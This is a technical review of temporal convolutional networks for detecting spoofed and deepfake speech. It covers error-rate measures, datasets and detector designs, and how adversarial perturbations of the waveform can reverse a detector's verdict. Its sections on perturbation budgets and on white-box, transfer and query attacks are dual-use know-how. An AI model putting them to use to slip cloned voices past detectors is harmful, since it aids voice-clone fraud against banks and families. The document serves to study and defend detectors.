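# Temporal convolutional networks for audio spoofing detection and their vulnerability to small adversarial perturbations

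## Spoofed speech, detectors and adversarial perturbations

Audio spoofing detection is the task of deciding, from a recording alone, whether a voice came live from a person or from a speech synthesiser, a voice converter or a loudspeaker. Researchers call live speech bona fide and the rest spoofed. A model that separates the two is called a detector or, in much of the literature, a countermeasure. Some detectors are temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), neural networks that apply layers of filters along a sequence. The inputs to each filter are spaced more widely from layer to layer, so a small network can cover several seconds of audio.

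An attacker can compute a change to a recording that is too small for most listeners to notice but reverses a neural detector's decision. Researchers have measured this vulnerability mostly on other convolutional detectors, whose internal layout differs from a TCN's. Those results are evidence about TCNs only to the extent that the two designs share the properties the attack exploits.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims claimed losses of more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which the caller clones the voice of a relative in trouble and asks for money. The true figure is probably higher, since this total excludes victims who never complained or never suspected a clone. The report's $893 million total for AI-related complaints is a poor measure of voice cloning because $632 million of it was investment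 fraud, where a cloned voice is one of several tools.

### Spoofing methods and the uses of a detector

Speech synthesis turns text into speech in the target's voice. Voice conversion alters a recording of someone else to sound like the target, without changing the words. Replay is a cruder attack in which the attacker records the target and plays the recording back. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, list human impersonation as a fourth class but consider its threat to voice login uncertain. They also wrote that synthesis and conversion usually take expertise, while anyone with cheap equipment can mount a replay attack. The claim about expertise is now dated, because pre-trained systems such as XTTS can clone a voice with no training on that speaker.

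A replayed recording contains a real human voice, so detectors have to identify it by traces of the loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone. Synthesised and converted speech carry traces of the software that generated them. A detector that has learned one set of traces may not recognise the other.

Detectors have two main uses, and the public challenge described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) has a track for each. The first is protecting voice login. A bank that identifies callers by voice uses automatic speaker verification, which compares the caller's voice with a stored sample of the customer's. A good clone resembles the customer closely enough to pass, so the bank also needs to check whether the speech is live. The second use is flagging fake recordings, such as a social media clip in which a politician appears to say something they never said. There may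 be no stored sample of the speaker to compare with such a recording.

Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, point out that the two uses differ in who or what the attacker has to deceive, and that replay, a standard attack on voice login, does not count as a deepfake. The difference also affects how quiet a perturbation has to be, because someone who posts a fake clip must get it past human listeners as well as the detector, while a person may never hear audio sent by phone to an automated login.

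### From waveform to verdict

At the usual rate of 16,000 samples per second, a four-second clip is a list of 64,000 numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. As is common, Kawa and colleagues convert their recordings to this rate, cut silences longer than 0.2 seconds, and trim or repeat each clip until it lasts about four seconds.

In two of the three detectors that Kawa and colleagues tested, the front end then cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds. It measures the energy at each frequency in each slice and condenses the result into 80 numbers, the linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC). This turns the 64,000 samples into roughly 400 time steps of 80 numbers each. A TCN with this front end would run its filters along those steps. Other detectors feed the waveform straight into the network.

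The network gives each recording a single score. In this report, a higher score means that the recording is more likely to be bona fide. The operator sets a threshold, accepts recordings that score above it and rejects the rest.

An attacker who wants a playable audio file has to alter the waveform, which is the start of this chain. The alteration can affect the network only if it survives the front end.

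A detector can make two kinds of error. In this report, a false alarm is a bona fide recording that the detector rejects, and a missed spoof is a spoofed recording that it accepts. The ASVspoof papers use the terms the other way round, so there a "miss" is a rejected bona fide recording and a "false alarm" is an accepted spoof.

### Reading an equal error rate

Raising the threshold catches more spoofs but also rejects more real speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. Suppose a detector gives five bona fide recordings the scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five spoofed ones the scores 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05.

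| Threshold | False alarms | Missed spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.68 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At 0.50 both rates are one in five, so the EER is 20%.

A detector whose scores are unrelated to the truth has an EER of about 50%, which is chance. Attack studies often report higher values. If the two lists above were swapped, so that the spoofed recordings had the higher scores, the EER would be 80%. If every spoofed recording outscores every bona fide one, the EER is 100%, and the detector still separates the two classes perfectly but with the labels reversed. Kawa and colleagues came close to this with SpecRNet, a small convolutional detector (not a TCN) that uses LFCC features. Its EER rose from 2.6% on clean recordings to 99% under the strongest setting of one attack. The operator could not fix this by inverting every verdict, because recordings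 that nobody has tampered with would still have scores in the normal order.

The EER can miss a successful attack because it depends only on the order of the scores, and testers find its threshold afterwards, using the correct labels. Suppose a detector scores all bona fide speech above 0.8 and all spoofs below 0.3, and the operator has fixed the threshold at 0.5. An attack that raises every spoof's score to 0.7 gets them all accepted, but the EER stays at zero because a threshold of 0.75 would still separate the classes. A low EER under attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, unless the study also reports error rates at a threshold chosen in advance.

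The EER also treats the two errors as equally bad. For the detection track of ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues replaced the EER with a weighted cost as the main measure. They assumed that one recording in twenty is spoofed and that accepting a spoof is ten times as bad as rejecting a real speaker. Because real speakers are nineteen times as common under that assumption, the false-alarm rate gets 1.9 times the weight of the missed-spoof rate. Most attack studies still use the EER.

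### Datasets, and attacks missing from the training data

Three datasets recur in work on these detectors. ASVspoof 2019 contains English speech from 107 speakers in two parts, one with synthesised and converted speech and the other with simulated replays. Fake or Real, also from 2019, contains human recordings and synthesised speech. *WaveFake* (Frank and Schönherr, 2021) contains ten sets of samples from six generator architectures, in English and Japanese; the version used in *SpecRNet* (2022) has 104,885 fake clips and 13,100 bona fide ones.

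How a dataset divides its spoofing methods between training and testing matters at least as much as its size. The synthesis and conversion part of ASVspoof 2019 has six spoofing algorithms in its training set and thirteen in its evaluation set, eleven of which are absent from training. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues designed it that way because an operator never knows which method the next attacker will use. A detector can do very well on familiar generators by learning quirks that the next generator may not have. Difficulty was also uneven within the 2019 challenge. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) analysed the entries of 62 teams and found that a few specific attacks or acoustic conditions dominated the results.

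Detectors can become much less accurate on unfamiliar data. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained twelve detectors on three datasets, including ASVspoof 2019. On the ASVspoof 2019 test set, the average EER was 5% for detectors that work on spectrograms and 10% for those that take raw audio. On ASVspoof 5, which they did not use for training, the averages were 41% and 43%. The paper describes its detectors as generalising well to unseen datasets, which is hard to reconcile with error rates so close to chance. Unfamiliar generators cannot explain the whole gap, because the newer test set also includes compressed audio and deliberately adversarial filtering. However, none of the the test audio contained perturbations optimised against these twelve detectors.

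### Perturbations and budgets

The waveform x is a list of samples on a scale from −1 to 1, and δ is a list of changes, one for each sample. An adversarial perturbation is a δ that the attacker chooses so that the detector misclassifies x + δ, while the size of δ stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. Studies measure the size of δ in two main ways.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample. With ε = 0.001, no sample may move by more than a thousandth, up or down.
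- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it limits the recording as a whole.

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over 64,000 samples, allows a change of about 0.0004 to each. The attacker can instead concentrate it in a tenth of a second and change each of those 1,600 samples by 0.0025. An L∞ budget caps the change to any single sample, but it lets the attacker change every sample by the full amount.

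Neither number is enough to determine whether a listener can hear the change, because that also depends on how loud the speech is. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the level of the speech with the level of the perturbation, in decibels. For speech with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05, a change of 0.001 at every sample gives an SNR of about 34 decibels. If the speech has a tenth of that amplitude, the same change gives an SNR of about 14 decibels, and a listener would be much more likely to notice the hiss.

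Kawa and colleagues chose their budgets by asking ten volunteers to rate the altered recordings. The volunteers could not hear the distortion at the lowest setting of each attack but could at the two higher settings, although the speech stayed intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The largest L∞ budget chosen this way was 0.001. For the same attack, Uddin and colleagues went up to 0.2, two hundred times as much. On a waveform with the amplitude of 0.05 used above, a change of 0.2 at every sample would be four times the size of the speech, so it makes little sense to call it imperceptible. When Uddin and colleagues checked audio quality for this attack, they used 0.001, the bottom of their range. Comparing error rates across studies therefore requires checking the budgets used.

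### What the attacker can get at

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the score with respect to the audio, which gives the direction to move each of the 64,000 samples to shift the score fastest. This is the most favourable position for an attacker. It applies when developers have published their detector, or when a defender wants to test the worst case.

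A transfer attack does not require full access to the target model. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses the altered recording against the target, hoping that both models respond to the same features. In the version Kawa and colleagues tested, the attacker knows the training data and the general preprocessing steps but has no access to the target network. An attacker with query access can instead submit recordings to the target and adjust them according to the scores or verdicts it returns. Success then depends on how many attempts the operator allows and how much each response reveals.

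### Ordinary noise and better fakes

Phone lines, cheap microphones and compression also alter a recording, often by far more than 0.001 per sample, but those changes aren't aimed at the detector. Uddin and colleagues tested random noise, drawn from a bell curve without reference to any model, and optimised attacks computed from the detector's gradients. The raw-audio detectors had an average EER of 30% on unaltered recordings. Random noise raised it to 47%, close to chance, as expected if noise mainly hides the traces a detector relies on. The strongest optimised attack raised it to 87%, far above the 50% expected by chance, so the scores were largely reversed. This contrast holds only for averages, since some individual detectors also did worse than chance under noise and filtering.

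Making a better fake is different from adding an adversarial perturbation. Speech from a synthesiser that leaves fewer traces is harder for any detector to catch, though the synthesiser's makers may not have considered detectors at all. An adversarial perturbation leaves the voice as it was, including any flaws, and is designed to make the model misclassify the recording. An attacker can add one to a mediocre fake so that it passes as genuine, or to a genuine recording so that it is flagged as fake.

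The line between spoofed speech and adversarial perturbations can blur in practice. The people who built the test attacks for ASVspoof 5 ran their cloned voices through stand-in detectors and tuned their synthesis systems according to the results, using query access to change the fake speech itself. Retraining a detector still has different effects on the two threats. If a defender retrains on samples from a new generator, the improvement lasts until another generator appears. Retraining on earlier perturbed recordings produces a model with new gradients, and an attacker with access to that model can compute a new perturbation for it.

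## How a temporal convolutional network covers seconds of audio

The traces of a fake may last a few milliseconds or lie in the timing of a whole sentence, so a detector needs filters that work at both scales. In a TCN, the early layers cover the short scale, and the later layers, whose filters read inputs spaced further apart in time, cover the long scale.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) set out what is now the standard design. It used "TCN" as a descriptive name for a family of networks and did not present it as a new invention. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) had already used the same kind of spaced filter to generate speech one sample at a time.

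### The dilated convolution

Each filter computes a weighted sum of a few inputs. Let x(t) be the input at time step t, let w(0) to w(k − 1) be the filter's k weights, and let d be the dilation, the spacing between the inputs it combines. The output is

y(t) = Σ w(i)·x(t − d·i), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

A filter with three weights and a dilation of 4 combines the inputs at steps 20, 16 and 12 to produce the output at step 20. It uses the same weights at every time step. A larger dilation lets the filter cover more time without adding weights.

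A filter with the weights 1 and −1 and a dilation of 1 subtracts the previous input from each input, so the inputs 2, 5, 4, 9 give the outputs 2, 3, −1, 5. With a dilation of 2, it subtracts the input two steps before, and the outputs are 2, 5, 2, 4. Training sets the weights, and a detector could use a filter like this one to pick out speech that changes too smoothly.

The convolution is causal because the formula uses only step t and earlier steps. At the start of a clip there are no earlier inputs, so the network adds (k − 1)d zeros in front. This padding also keeps the output the same length as the input. The first output in the example is the difference between the first input and one of these zeros, so it reflects the padding, not the speech.

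In a real network, every time step holds a list of numbers, such as the 80 LFCC values described earlier, and every layer has many filters. Each filter takes a weighted sum of all the numbers, or channels, across its k positions. A layer with 64 filters of width three over 64 channels has 12,288 weights, whatever its dilation.

### Residual blocks and the receptive field

Bai and colleagues group the convolutions in pairs. A block applies a dilated causal convolution, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), and then does both again with the same dilation. During training it also switches off whole channels at random, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Finally the block adds its original input to the result and applies ReLU once more:

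output = ReLU(x + F(x)),

where F stands for the two convolutions and the steps around them. If x and F(x) have different numbers of channels, a convolution of width one converts x first. The addition means that each block has to learn only a correction to its input, which makes deep stacks easier to train.

The receptive field is the stretch of input that can influence one output. A single convolution extends it by (k − 1)d steps into the past, and the extensions of successive layers add up. With two convolutions in each block, the receptive field is

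R = 1 + 2(k − 1)Σd,

where Σd is the sum of the blocks' dilations. In the standard design the dilation doubles from block to block (1, 2, 4 and so on), so n blocks give Σd = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra block therefore roughly doubles the reach for the same number of additional weights. Without dilation, a stack of two-weight filters gains one step per layer and would need 63,999 layers to cover the 64,000 samples of a four-second clip. With doubling it needs 16.

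The factor of two in the formula is the number of convolutions per block, which varies between networks. WaveNet has one dilated convolution per layer, so its series of dilations from 1 to 512 covers 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. WaveNet repeats the series to cover more audio. *PTMTD* (2026), a detector of cyber-attacks on power networks, also has one convolution per level. With three levels of width-three filters, it covers 15 steps, compared with the 29 it would cover with two convolutions per level.

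### From many outputs to one score

The stack produces an output at every time step, and the detector must combine these to score the whole clip. It can use only the last output, average over time, or take each channel's maximum over the clip. A glitch lasting a tenth of a second accounts for one fortieth of the time steps averaged over a four-second clip, but it can set the maximum on its own. Hua, Teoh and Zhang (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Synthetic Speech Detection*, found the maximum more effective than the average in both of their waveform detectors. One or a few final layers then turn the pooled values into one number for bona fide speech and one for spoofed speech.

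Pooling over time lets the whole clip influence the score even when the receptive field is shorter than the clip. For example, a network with a one-second receptive field can combine evidence of spoofing from all parts of a four-second clip, but none of its filters can compare the rhythm of the first second with that of the last.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a TCN runs on a spectrogram and has filters of width three and six blocks with dilations from 1 to 32. The dilations sum to 63, so its receptive field is 1 + 2 × 2 × 63 = 253 steps. Huang and Hain (2020), in *Improving Audio Anomalies Recognition Using Temporal Convolutional Attention Networks*, cut two-second speech clips into slices that start every 16 milliseconds, which gives about 124 slices per clip. The six-block network would cover about twice that length, and five blocks would be just enough, covering 125 steps. *MambaPD* (2026)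 includes a TCN with the same 253-step receptive field as a baseline for detecting Parkinson's disease from brain recordings, where it covers only a quarter of the 1,024-step input.

The second case is a real spoofing detector, Res2TCNGuard, which Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2024) built in *Capsule-based and TCN-based Approaches for Spoofing Detection in Voice Biometry*. It has about 172,000 parameters and takes the raw waveform as input. A bank of band-pass filters first splits the sound into frequency bands, and training adjusts only the lower and upper limits of each band. An encoder treats the filter output as an image with frequency and time as its axes. Its residual blocks divide their channels into four groups and add the result from each group to the input of the next, so later groups draw on a wider area. At the end of each block, the encoder keeps only the largest of every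 three values along the time axis.

Res2TCNGuard then makes two sequences from this image. The time sequence holds the largest value across all frequencies at each moment, and the frequency sequence holds the largest value across all moments in each band. Each sequence goes through its own TCN, and fully connected layers combine the two results into a score.

Both TCNs have five blocks with two-weight filters and dilations from 1 to 16, so the receptive field is 1 + 2 × 1 × 31 = 63 steps. If the encoder shortens the time axis six times, each time by a factor of three, one step of the time sequence corresponds to 3⁶ = 729 samples, or 46 milliseconds. The 63 steps then span 45,927 samples, about 2.9 seconds. Hugging Face's *Res2TCNGuard* page specifies an input of 64,600 samples, about four seconds, so one output of the time TCN would cover roughly 70% of the clip.

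The 2.9-second figure assumes six encoder blocks and no other pooling. Pooling by another factor of three would extend the span to 8.6 seconds, longer than the whole clip. The encoder also has units that average each channel over the entire clip and rescale the channel accordingly, so every step depends to some degree on all of the audio. The TCN itself, however, can relate moments only within a 2.9-second span.

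The second TCN's sequence is ordered by frequency, so neighbouring positions are neighbouring frequency bands, which have no temporal order. A causal filter on this axis combines each band only with bands on one side of it, a restriction that nothing about speech requires.

### Cues that unfold over time

According to *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021), spoofing can leave traces in the frequency content of speech or in its timing, depending on the spoofing algorithm. The timing cues range in length from a few hundredths of a second to whole sentences.

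The shortest cues are changes from one slice of audio to the next. Generated speech can be too smooth, and a recording with a few fake words spliced in can change abruptly at the joins. *Frame-level Temporal Difference Learning for Partial Deepfake Speech Detection* (2025) describes a detector that relies on these changes, measuring them first over a short stretch of time and then over a longer one. The first blocks of a TCN cover enough audio to include these cues.

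Measuring pauses and the lengths of individual speech sounds requires a longer stretch of audio. *A Review of Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Processing* (Mehrish, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the properties for which features taken directly from the waveform can be useful. Preprocessing can remove these cues. Kawa and colleagues, for example, cut long silences, so their detectors never received an unnaturally long pause.

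Stress and intonation extend over whole words and phrases. WaveNet, with a receptive field of 240 milliseconds, produced speech that sounded natural from moment to moment but sometimes stressed the wrong words. Van den Oord and colleagues suggested that the receptive field was too short to capture long-range changes in pitch. They eliminated the fault by supplying the pitch from a separate model that ran at 200 steps per second. A detector with the same receptive field as WaveNet would probably have trouble catching this fault.

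### Covering a stretch of audio and using it

The receptive field is an upper limit, and a trained network may use much less, partly because of how its convolutions are arranged. In a Res2TCNGuard TCN, ten two-weight convolutions create 1,024 routes from the inputs to one output, not counting the shortcuts around the blocks. Of these, 32 start at the input 31 steps back, but only one starts at the oldest input, 62 steps back. The shortcuts add more routes, mostly from recent inputs. Unless training puts unusually large weights on the single route from the oldest input, that input will have little effect.

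A TCN can learn to use inputs from far back in a sequence when the task requires it. Bai and colleagues gave networks ten digits followed by a long run of zeros, and trained them to reproduce the digits at the end. The TCN recalled the digits perfectly at every length tested. An LSTM and a GRU, both recurrent networks of the same size as the TCN, fell below 20% accuracy before the sequence length reached 50 and 200 respectively.

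Detecting fakes does not necessarily require a network to use a long stretch of audio, because a local glitch may be enough to identify one. The evidence that extra reach helps on audio is weak. Huang and Hain trained networks to tell five kinds of distortion apart in speech, a task related to spoofing detection. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, accuracy rose unevenly from 48.6% with the smallest dilation to a peak of 56.3%, then dropped to 52.3% with the largest. Borodin and colleagues got no improvement from deeper TCNs in Res2TCNGuard. Hua and colleagues raised the largest dilation in one of their detectors from 8 to 128, which nearly quadrupled its parameters but cut the EER only from 4.04% to 3.75%. This gain may be due to chance, because retraining the same model from scratch could change the results as much as changing the configuration did.

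Hua and colleagues also found that training on two-second clips gave a much higher error rate than training on six-second clips, while five-second clips were only slightly worse. The benefit of longer clips need not come from patterns that last several seconds, because a longer clip also gives the network more chances to find a short pattern.

*TO-Rawnet* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result for dilation. It puts dilated residual blocks, with dilations up to 32, into RawNet2, an established waveform detector. On ASVspoof 2019, the best of three sizes had an error rate more than a third below the original's, but the error rate on ASVspoof 2021 barely changed. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to long-term dependencies in speech, but RawNet2 ends in a recurrent layer that could already carry information across the whole clip. The experiment is therefore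 good evidence that the new blocks helped on one dataset, but much weaker evidence that long-term dependencies were the reason.

### When causality helps

During a live phone call, a causal network can update its output as each slice of audio arrives. A network with centred filters, which use inputs on both sides of the current step, has to wait for later slices. With the 253-step receptive field worked out above, it would need 126 future slices, or about two seconds of audio, to finish the output for the current step. That delay may be acceptable on a bank call that lasts minutes.

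A causal network computes each output from only current and earlier audio, even when the recording is finished and the later audio is available. Its earliest outputs are therefore based mostly on padding, and a detector that averages over time gives them the same weight as later outputs, which draw on more audio. This limitation matters less when the detector uses only the last output and that output's receptive field covers the whole clip.

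Several designers have therefore used non-causal filters when they had whole recordings. Hua and colleagues padded their inputs on both sides. *Revisiting Meter Tracking in Carnatic Music using Deep Learning Approaches* (2025) describes a TCN that finds beats with filters centred on the current moment. Van den Oord and colleagues added non-causal convolutions when they adapted WaveNet to recognise speech sounds. Res2TCNGuard keeps the causal filters, but they don't make it faster on a live call because its encoder averages over the full four seconds before the TCNs start.

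### Recurrent networks and attention

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, carrying a hidden state that summarizes the earlier steps. In principle, it can use information from any earlier step, but it cannot start on step 200 before finishing step 199. During training, the error signal also has to travel back through every step, shrinking or growing on the way. A TCN can process all steps of a layer in parallel, and its error signal travels back through the network's layers rather than through every time step. Bai and colleagues found that gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs and GRUs, also tend to need more memory than TCNs during training.

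The memory advantage reverses when audio arrives live, because a recurrent network has to keep only its hidden state, while a causal TCN has to store past values for every layer. The 253-step example has to store 252 time steps across its twelve convolutions. This is still modest for a small network, and *Lightweight Neural Architecture Search for Temporal Convolutional Networks at the Edge* (Risso, Burrello and colleagues, 2023) describes TCNs as well suited to low-power devices because they use memory and energy efficiently.

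In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, the TCN did best on most tests, but a GRU did about as well at adding two marked numbers in a long sequence, and a tuned LSTM was better at predicting words in a small text collection. None of the tests involved spoofed speech.

Attention compares every time step with every other, so a single layer reaches across the whole clip. The cost grows with the square of the length. For a four-second clip of 400 steps, one attention layer computes 160,000 weights, while the six-block TCN above applies its filter taps 14,400 times per channel pair. Doubling the clip quadruples the first number and only doubles the second. (The comparison is rough, since the two operations differ in cost.)

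Attention-based detectors can be small, however. AASIST, which links points in time and frequency through graph attention, has 297,000 parameters, and its light version has 85,000, about half as many as Res2TCNGuard. AASIST reduces computation by discarding less relevant points as it goes. Jung and colleagues note that the order of the points has no meaning in their graph. Any information about order therefore has to come from the encoder before it, whereas a TCN preserves order throughout.

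Some networks combine dilated convolutions with attention. Huang and Hain added an attention layer after each dilated convolution to let the network give less weight to irrelevant moments. Their network did better than a plain TCN at most noise levels. *SpAArSIST* (2026) describes newer versions of AASIST that place the graph attention after a large speech encoder pretrained on unlabelled audio.

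### How close other detectors are to a TCN

None of the spoofing detectors described so far is a standard TCN from end to end. Res2TCNGuard has a two-dimensional encoder before its TCNs, and TO-RawNet, the modified RawNet2, has a recurrent layer after its dilated blocks. The ResNet-TCN in *Deep Spectro-temporal Artifacts for Detecting Synthesized Speech* (2022) combines temporal convolutional blocks with an 18-layer residual network and uses four parallel branches to vary the receptive field.

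Other detectors filter along time but lack the standard TCN stack. The TCN descends directly from time-delay neural networks, which date from the 1980s. Bai and colleagues consider a TCN without dilation or residual blocks to be essentially a time-delay network with padding added. Inc-TSSDNet, one of two detectors by Hua and colleagues, applies several dilations side by side within each module, so a module's reach depends on its widest branch, not on the sum of its branches. Their other detector, Res-TSSDNet, has residual blocks but no dilation. The original RawNet2 also filters along time and ends with a recurrent layer.

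Ordinary two-dimensional networks are less similar to temporal convolutional networks. They slide small filters over time and frequency together, treating the spectrogram as an image. Examples include SpecRNet and the LCNN-LSTM that *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (2022) uses for comparison. The LCNN-LSTM adds recurrent layers to a light convolutional network. AASIST and its predecessor RawGAT-ST, introduced in *End-to-End Spectro-Temporal Graph Attention Networks for Speaker Verification Anti-Spoofing* (2021), combine a convolutional encoder with graph attention.

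| Closeness | Design | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TCN | Stacked dilated causal convolutions with residual blocks | None of the detectors above |
| Partial TCN | Dilated temporal blocks alongside other large components | Res2TCNGuard, TO-RawNet, ResNet-TCN |
| Close relative | One-dimensional filters along time, without the standard dilated stack | Time-delay networks, Inc-TSSDNet, Res-TSSDNet, RawNet2 |
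| Distant relative | Two-dimensional convolutions, sometimes with recurrence or graph attention | SpecRNet, LCNN-LSTM, RawGAT-ST, AASIST |
| Different family | A large pretrained speech encoder does most of the work | Newer versions of AASIST |

The scale ranks detectors by how they process time, but an attack may exploit another part of the model. Res2TCNGuard's band-pass filters and general encoder design come from AASIST, though the two detectors are far apart on the scale. A perturbation that disrupts those early stages could affect both detectors, regardless of their later stages.

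## How well these detectors work when nobody attacks them

On ASVspoof 2019, the usual benchmark, Res2TCNGuard has an EER of 1.49%, or about one error in every 67 recordings. Another detector, much closer to the standard TCN design, has an EER of 46% to 49% on recordings from datasets it wasn't trained on, barely better than guessing. The two networks differ in many ways, but much of the gap comes from the choice of test recordings.

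### Results on the designers' own benchmarks

The phrase "temporal convolutional" appeared in spoofing detection before the standard TCN design existed. In *Spoofing speech detection using temporal convolutional neural network*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2016) tested a network on ASVspoof 2015, an earlier edition of the challenge, with five types of input features. They covered a long stretch of time with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so their network is related to the TCN but is not an early example of it. The network markedly improved detection of unit selection, a synthesis method that joins short pieces of recorded speech. Because each piece is genuine, traces are likely to appear at the joins, and a filter that runs along time is well suited to finding them.

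*A Deep Learning Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Khochare, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) applied a TCN to mel-spectrograms, which space frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The TCN correctly classified 92% of the test recordings from the Fake or Real dataset. On the same dataset, conventional machine-learning methods were much less accurate, and standard image-recognition networks were about as accurate. Accuracy is harder to compare across studies than the EER because it depends on the threshold and on the mix of real and fake clips.

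The ADD 2022 challenge set a harder task. Its training recordings were clean Mandarin speech, but one track tested detectors on noisy recordings that included unfamiliar fakes. The ResNet-TCN in *Deep Spectro-temporal Artifacts for Detecting Synthesized Speech* had an EER of 26.42%, the best of its team's seven networks. RawNet2 reached 26.86%, and a two-dimensional network with the same input features as the ResNet-TCN reached 28.17%. The ResNet-TCN's small lead may not be due to the TCN, since only that network had trained on clips with artificial fade-ins and fade-outs. Fine-tuning on 1,000 extra recordings that the organisers supplied for adaptation cut RawNet2's EER from 43.17% to 26.86%, but it lowered the EERs of the team's two-dimensional networks by at most 3.5 percentage points. All seven networks combined reached 25.91% and placed fourth.

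Borodin and colleagues compare Res2TCNGuard with published results on ASVspoof 2019. Its EER was about 1.5%, compared with 0.83% for AASIST, 1.06% for RawGAT-ST and 1.64% for Res-TSSDNet. The test set has 7,355 bona fide and 63,882 spoofed recordings, so at these error rates Res2TCNGuard would reject about 50 more bona fide recordings than AASIST and accept about 420 more spoofs.

One published figure per detector is not enough to rank detectors that differ by half a percentage point, because chance can produce differences of this size. Borodin and colleagues warn that their results may vary because the detector receives a random excerpt of each recording. Hua and colleagues trained each of their two networks more than 30 times with identical settings, and one run of Res-TSSDNet ended with an EER above 4%, compared with the published 1.64%.

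Borodin and colleagues also tried other front ends for Res2TCNGuard. These greatly improved its results on the development set, which has the same spoofing algorithms as the training set, but made them much worse on the evaluation set. Choosing a front end from the development results alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

### A standard TCN on unfamiliar datasets

Firc, Malinka and Hanáček (2024), in *Deepfake Speech Detection*, rebuilt the network of Khochare and colleagues and tested it much more widely. They built several TCNs with different filter widths, using causal, dilated convolutions from a public TCN library. The original paper did not explain its custom pooling layer, so they replaced it with average pooling. This detector and the original are the closest to a standard TCN of those described so far.

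The input was a two-second clip in one of seven forms. The first three were an ordinary spectrogram, a mel-spectrogram and MFCC, a compact summary of the mel-spectrogram. The next two, the constant-Q and variable-Q spectrograms, have finer frequency resolution at low pitches. The sixth was computed with a bank of recursive filters, and the seventh, a chromagram, sorts the energy into the twelve notes of the musical scale.

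Firc and colleagues trained a detector for each of seven forms of input on each of four datasets. They tested each detector on held-out recordings from the dataset it was trained on and on six other datasets. The results below combine the seven forms.

| Training data | EER on held-out data from the same dataset | EER on the six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or Real, two-second clips | 7.0% | 38.5% to 55.9% on five, 100% on one |
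| Fake or Real, re-recorded | 2.1% | 22.6% to 51.9% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 23.4% | 31.0% to 51.3% |
| WaveFake | 7.3% | 47.0% on one, 100% on five |

The 7.0% in the first row is in line with the 92% accuracy that Khochare and colleagues reported for the same kind of clips. This good result does not carry over to other recordings. Six of the cross-dataset results are 100%, and only four are below 45%. The two lowest come from closely related datasets. The 22.6% is for detectors trained on clips played through a loudspeaker and tested on the originals of such clips. The 31.0% is for detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on its 2021 successor.

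When Firc and colleagues pooled the scores from all the unfamiliar datasets, the EER ranged from 45.85% for the mel-spectrogram to 49.05% for the recursive filters. MFCC was the best input on familiar data but second to last here. These results are all close to chance, so the ranking is a weak basis for choosing an input. An attacker who uses an unfamiliar speech generator against such a detector may not need an adversarial perturbation.

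The 100% values are suspicious. Taken literally, they mean the scores are perfectly reversed, and it is hard to see why training on WaveFake would cause this on five datasets but produce 47% on a sixth.

A fault in the calculation is more likely. Suppose a detector gives every recording a score of 0. Any threshold then either accepts everything or rejects everything, so one error rate is 100%, the other is zero, and they are never equal. A program that has to return a single EER may return 0% or 100%. Firc and colleagues describe a related problem in detectors trained on small amounts of data. Nearly all the scores from the mel and MFCC versions were close to 0, and the EER fluctuated although the detectors' performance hardly changed. They do not use this to explain the 100% cells, and attribute the poor results to WaveFake's narrow range of speech generators. Both explanations could be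 true, since a detector that has learned only a few related generators might give everything else the same score. It would then have been useless on those datasets, but not systematically wrong. When an attack study reports an EER of 100%, it is also worth checking whether the scores are all the same.

On ASVspoof 2019, this TCN's 23.4% is far worse than Res2TCNGuard's 1.49%. The encoder in front of Res2TCNGuard's TCNs may account for much of the difference, but the two detectors also differ in clip length, input and training. Borodin and colleagues don't report testing the encoder without the TCNs, so their results don't show how much the TCNs add.

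Detectors without a TCN also show this steep drop on unfamiliar data. *Dual-Stream Temporal Convolutional Neural Network for Voice Presentation Attack Detection* (Gonzalez-Soler, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that, despite its name, has no TCN. It cuts two kinds of spectrogram into five slices each, runs an image network on every slice, and passes the results to four LSTM layers, which model changes over time. The version that did best on unfamiliar fakes had an average EER below 0.1% on synthesised and converted speech from known algorithms and 7.56% on speech from unknown ones. On ASVspoof 2021 its average was 35.61%, worse than the 27.14% of an older method based on hand-designed image features.

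### Whether temporal reach earns the result

Hua and colleagues came closest to testing whether a long reach helps detect spoofed speech. As described earlier, adding wider dilations slightly improved Inc-TSSDNet. This improvement is hard to attribute to reach alone, because each new dilation adds a parallel branch with its own filters, so the network also grew from 0.09 to 0.34 million parameters. A fair test would compare the wider network with one that has the same number of branches but only small dilations, which Hua and colleagues did not include.

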